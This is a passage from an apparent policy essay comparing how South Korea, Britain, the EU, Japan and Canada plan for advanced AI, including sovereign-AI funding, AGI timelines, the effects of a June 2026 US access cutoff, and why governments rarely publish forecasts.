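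South Korea's funding is too small for its ambition, at 15 percent of what Leicht thinks a joint frontier project would cost, and South Korea would be spending it alone. The money could pay for a good fallback model and a stronger chip industry. South Korea also joined the American-led Pax Silica, which makes sense only if it expects the United States to remain a usable partner. Brookings sees such membership as the default for middle powers that have not built their own framework.

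The European's *Britain must shape AI future* quotes Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that the country could either shape its AI future or be "left at its mercy and whim". She said that five companies controlled 70 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60 percent a year earlier.

The programme she had launched on 16 April 2026, in the speech *Tech Secretary launches Sovereign AI* (Kendall, 2026), has £500 million to help British AI companies grow. That is well under 1 percent of the cost of Leicht's project. The sum is reasonable if the government wants a larger share of an ordinary industry, but far too small if it thinks its independence is at stake. A parliamentary committee also asked about the term, and Kendall had to send it a definition of sovereign AI capability and explain how to measure it.

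Chatham House mixes the two expectations. It judges fully homegrown AI unrealistic for Britain, but also writes that a single British-founded frontier laboratory "could make all the difference" to the country's prospects.

A remark by the AI minister suggests he expected slow change. *How AI sovereignty has eclipsed safety as UK government's prime concern* (Hersey, 2026) reports his view that the AI Security Institute needs no new legal powers because the government can regulate quickly if something goes wrong. This is plausible if problems appear gradually, but drafting a bill could easily take longer than a three-month takeoff.

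Andy Burnham's government, which took office in 2026, has moved AI policy into a taskforce in the prime minister's office. In July, Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* found no unified strategy. By October, the government had "doubled down on its ambitions for AI", according to *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026), but higher ambitions don't show what kind of AI it expects.

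### The EU and what officials know

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave the clearest forecast of any of these leaders in a 2025 speech on the EU budget. When governments negotiated the current budget, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it "already next year", in 2026. In its AI Continent Action Plan, the Commission likewise anticipates that the next generation of frontier models could be a leap towards AGI "matching human capabilities". Both statements appear in *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study of European preparedness.

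The EU's main measures don't fit that date. Its first AI gigafactories will probably not open until mid-2028, two years after von der Leyen expected AI to approach human reasoning. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts only 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and that its models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They think EU strategies have become more ambitious but are still too small, too slow and too poorly coordinated for AGI.

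Their own forecast is more cautious than von der Leyen's. They think AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because by AGI they mean AI that matches people at most economically useful mental work, while von der Leyen's "approach human reasoning" is much vaguer. They finished their research in November 2025, so they could not consider the rapid progress of 2026 or the June cutoff.

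The study's most useful finding concerns how well officials can follow the frontier. It compares the public bodies that do this work:

- Britain had at least 300 people working on AI policy and on tracking its progress, according to informed estimates. Its AI Security Institute started with £100 million and was exempt from many civil service rules on hiring and pay.
- The EU's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half as much. It has strong legal powers to get information from companies, but it hires more slowly and can't work on defence or national security.
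- France linked its existing institutes in a network that can work on national security. Critics worry that its budget is less secure and that the institutes may become rivals.
- Germany had no equivalent body and did not take part in the international network of AI safety institutes.

Whether a government publishes an AI timeline is poor evidence of how well it understands AI. Britain had the strongest team but no public timeline, and the EU had a weaker team despite publishing the boldest timeline. Negele and colleagues think Europe already has enough experts to fix the problem if governments hire them. They want the Commission's president to order a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness.

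### Changes after June 2026

Japan is the best test of whether the June cutoff changed stated policy, because its government published one version of its plan before the American order and two after it. The Cabinet Office published the first as *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) and the second, a draft, as *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026).

| Date | What the government wanted to control |
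|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | A general promise of "autonomy and indispensability" |
| 19 June 2026, a week after the order | Computing, data platforms and applications for government, defence and critical infrastructure, with "resilience against disruptions" |
| 14 July 2026, two weeks after the limits ended | The same list, with models added |

The new word matters because controlling the servers doesn't secure the models, as the June order showed. The timing suggests the cutoff may have influenced the change, but Japan's December plan had already called for foundation models that took sovereignty and national security into account.

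Other parts of the revision have earlier causes. The governing Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) had called in May for a shift from "Sovereign AI" to "AI Sovereignty". Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) attributes the early revision to rapid progress in AI, and says the government had cyberattacks and Anthropic's Mythos in mind. The government was at first more worried about what the model could do to Japan than about losing access to it.

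Canada's government published its strategy before the order, which mostly confirmed the strategy's warning. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Anthropic had given Canada access to Mythos earlier that month. Aidan Gomez, who co-founded and runs Cohere, called the American decision a "massive wake-up call", though his company would gain customers if Canadians stopped trusting American suppliers.

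The EU moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica in late June, within weeks of a Commission spokesman's complaint about discrimination against partners. Brookings reports that France had at first opposed joining. The decision was probably under way before the order, but the order didn't stop it. A buyer with no alternative supplier has a reason to improve relations with the one it has, especially after a scare.

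In Britain, most of the pressure has come from outside government. In July, Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argued that a strategy based only on close ties with the United States looked less sensible than before. In October, Chatham House urged Britain to help other middle powers co-operate. In December, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) proposed using Britain's G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of increasingly powerful AI. This would need American and Chinese support.

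Krasodomski's proposal would require Britain to be more open about what it expects from AI. A government can ask other middle powers to buy AI together without saying how powerful AI will become, but it can hardly ask the United States and China to guard against losing control of AI unless it is willing to say that this could happen.

### Why governments rarely give dates

The most obvious reason is uncertainty. One of the best-known forecasters changed his forecast by about a year in three months, and the advisers governments listen to disagree by decades. Canada's government consulted a 28-member task force and received more than 11,000 submissions. A group that large could agree that AI matters but would be unlikely to agree on a year.

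Predicting when transformative AI will arrive also creates political problems. In polling that the Canadian government cites, only 34 percent of Canadians think AI is good for society, and half consider it a threat to humanity. The government believes low trust is holding back adoption, its main goal. Telling the same public that AI might soon do most office work would make that goal harder to reach, even if the forecast were right.

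A government that publishes a forecast is also obliged to act on it. If it said it expected superhuman AI in 2029, it would have to explain why its target for business adoption was 2034. Some governments may avoid making forecasts for this reason, while others may keep theirs private. Britain's AI Security Institute has a team that studies "critical uncertainties regarding AI trajectories" and briefs senior decision-makers, so ministers may know of forecasts that don't appear in any public plan.

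Many countries may also see no need to predict when AGI will arrive. Chatham House finds that middle powers build AI capabilities for national security, economic growth, better public services, geopolitical position and national values. It concludes that only the United States and China want to dominate the frontier. A health ministry can start work on shortening waiting lists without knowing when AGI will arrive, but the question is harder to avoid for a defence ministry deciding whether to rely on foreign models for the next fifteen years.

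### Plans that work without a forecast

A plan can be robust without a stated timeline if its measures are useful in several futures and the government can change it quickly. Japan's plan meets these conditions best. The government promises to revise it roughly every year, as a "perpetual beta", and the first revision took less than seven months. Japan also wants to run several models side by side and give its AI safety institute more technical staff. Canada promises updates too, but without a schedule, and its "build-partner-buy" rule lets it make a different choice for each part of the system.

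Revising a national AI plan once a year suits a slow takeoff better than a fast one. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between revisions. A takeoff lasting three months could begin and end between two scheduled reviews.

Neither government says what evidence would make it change course. Both could do so without making a forecast. Japan's next revision, for example, could set out what hospitals and power companies should do if the best foreign models became unavailable for six months, and which minister would decide. People who expect superintelligence in 2028 could agree on such a plan with people who never expect it, because the plan wouldn't depend on when it would be needed.
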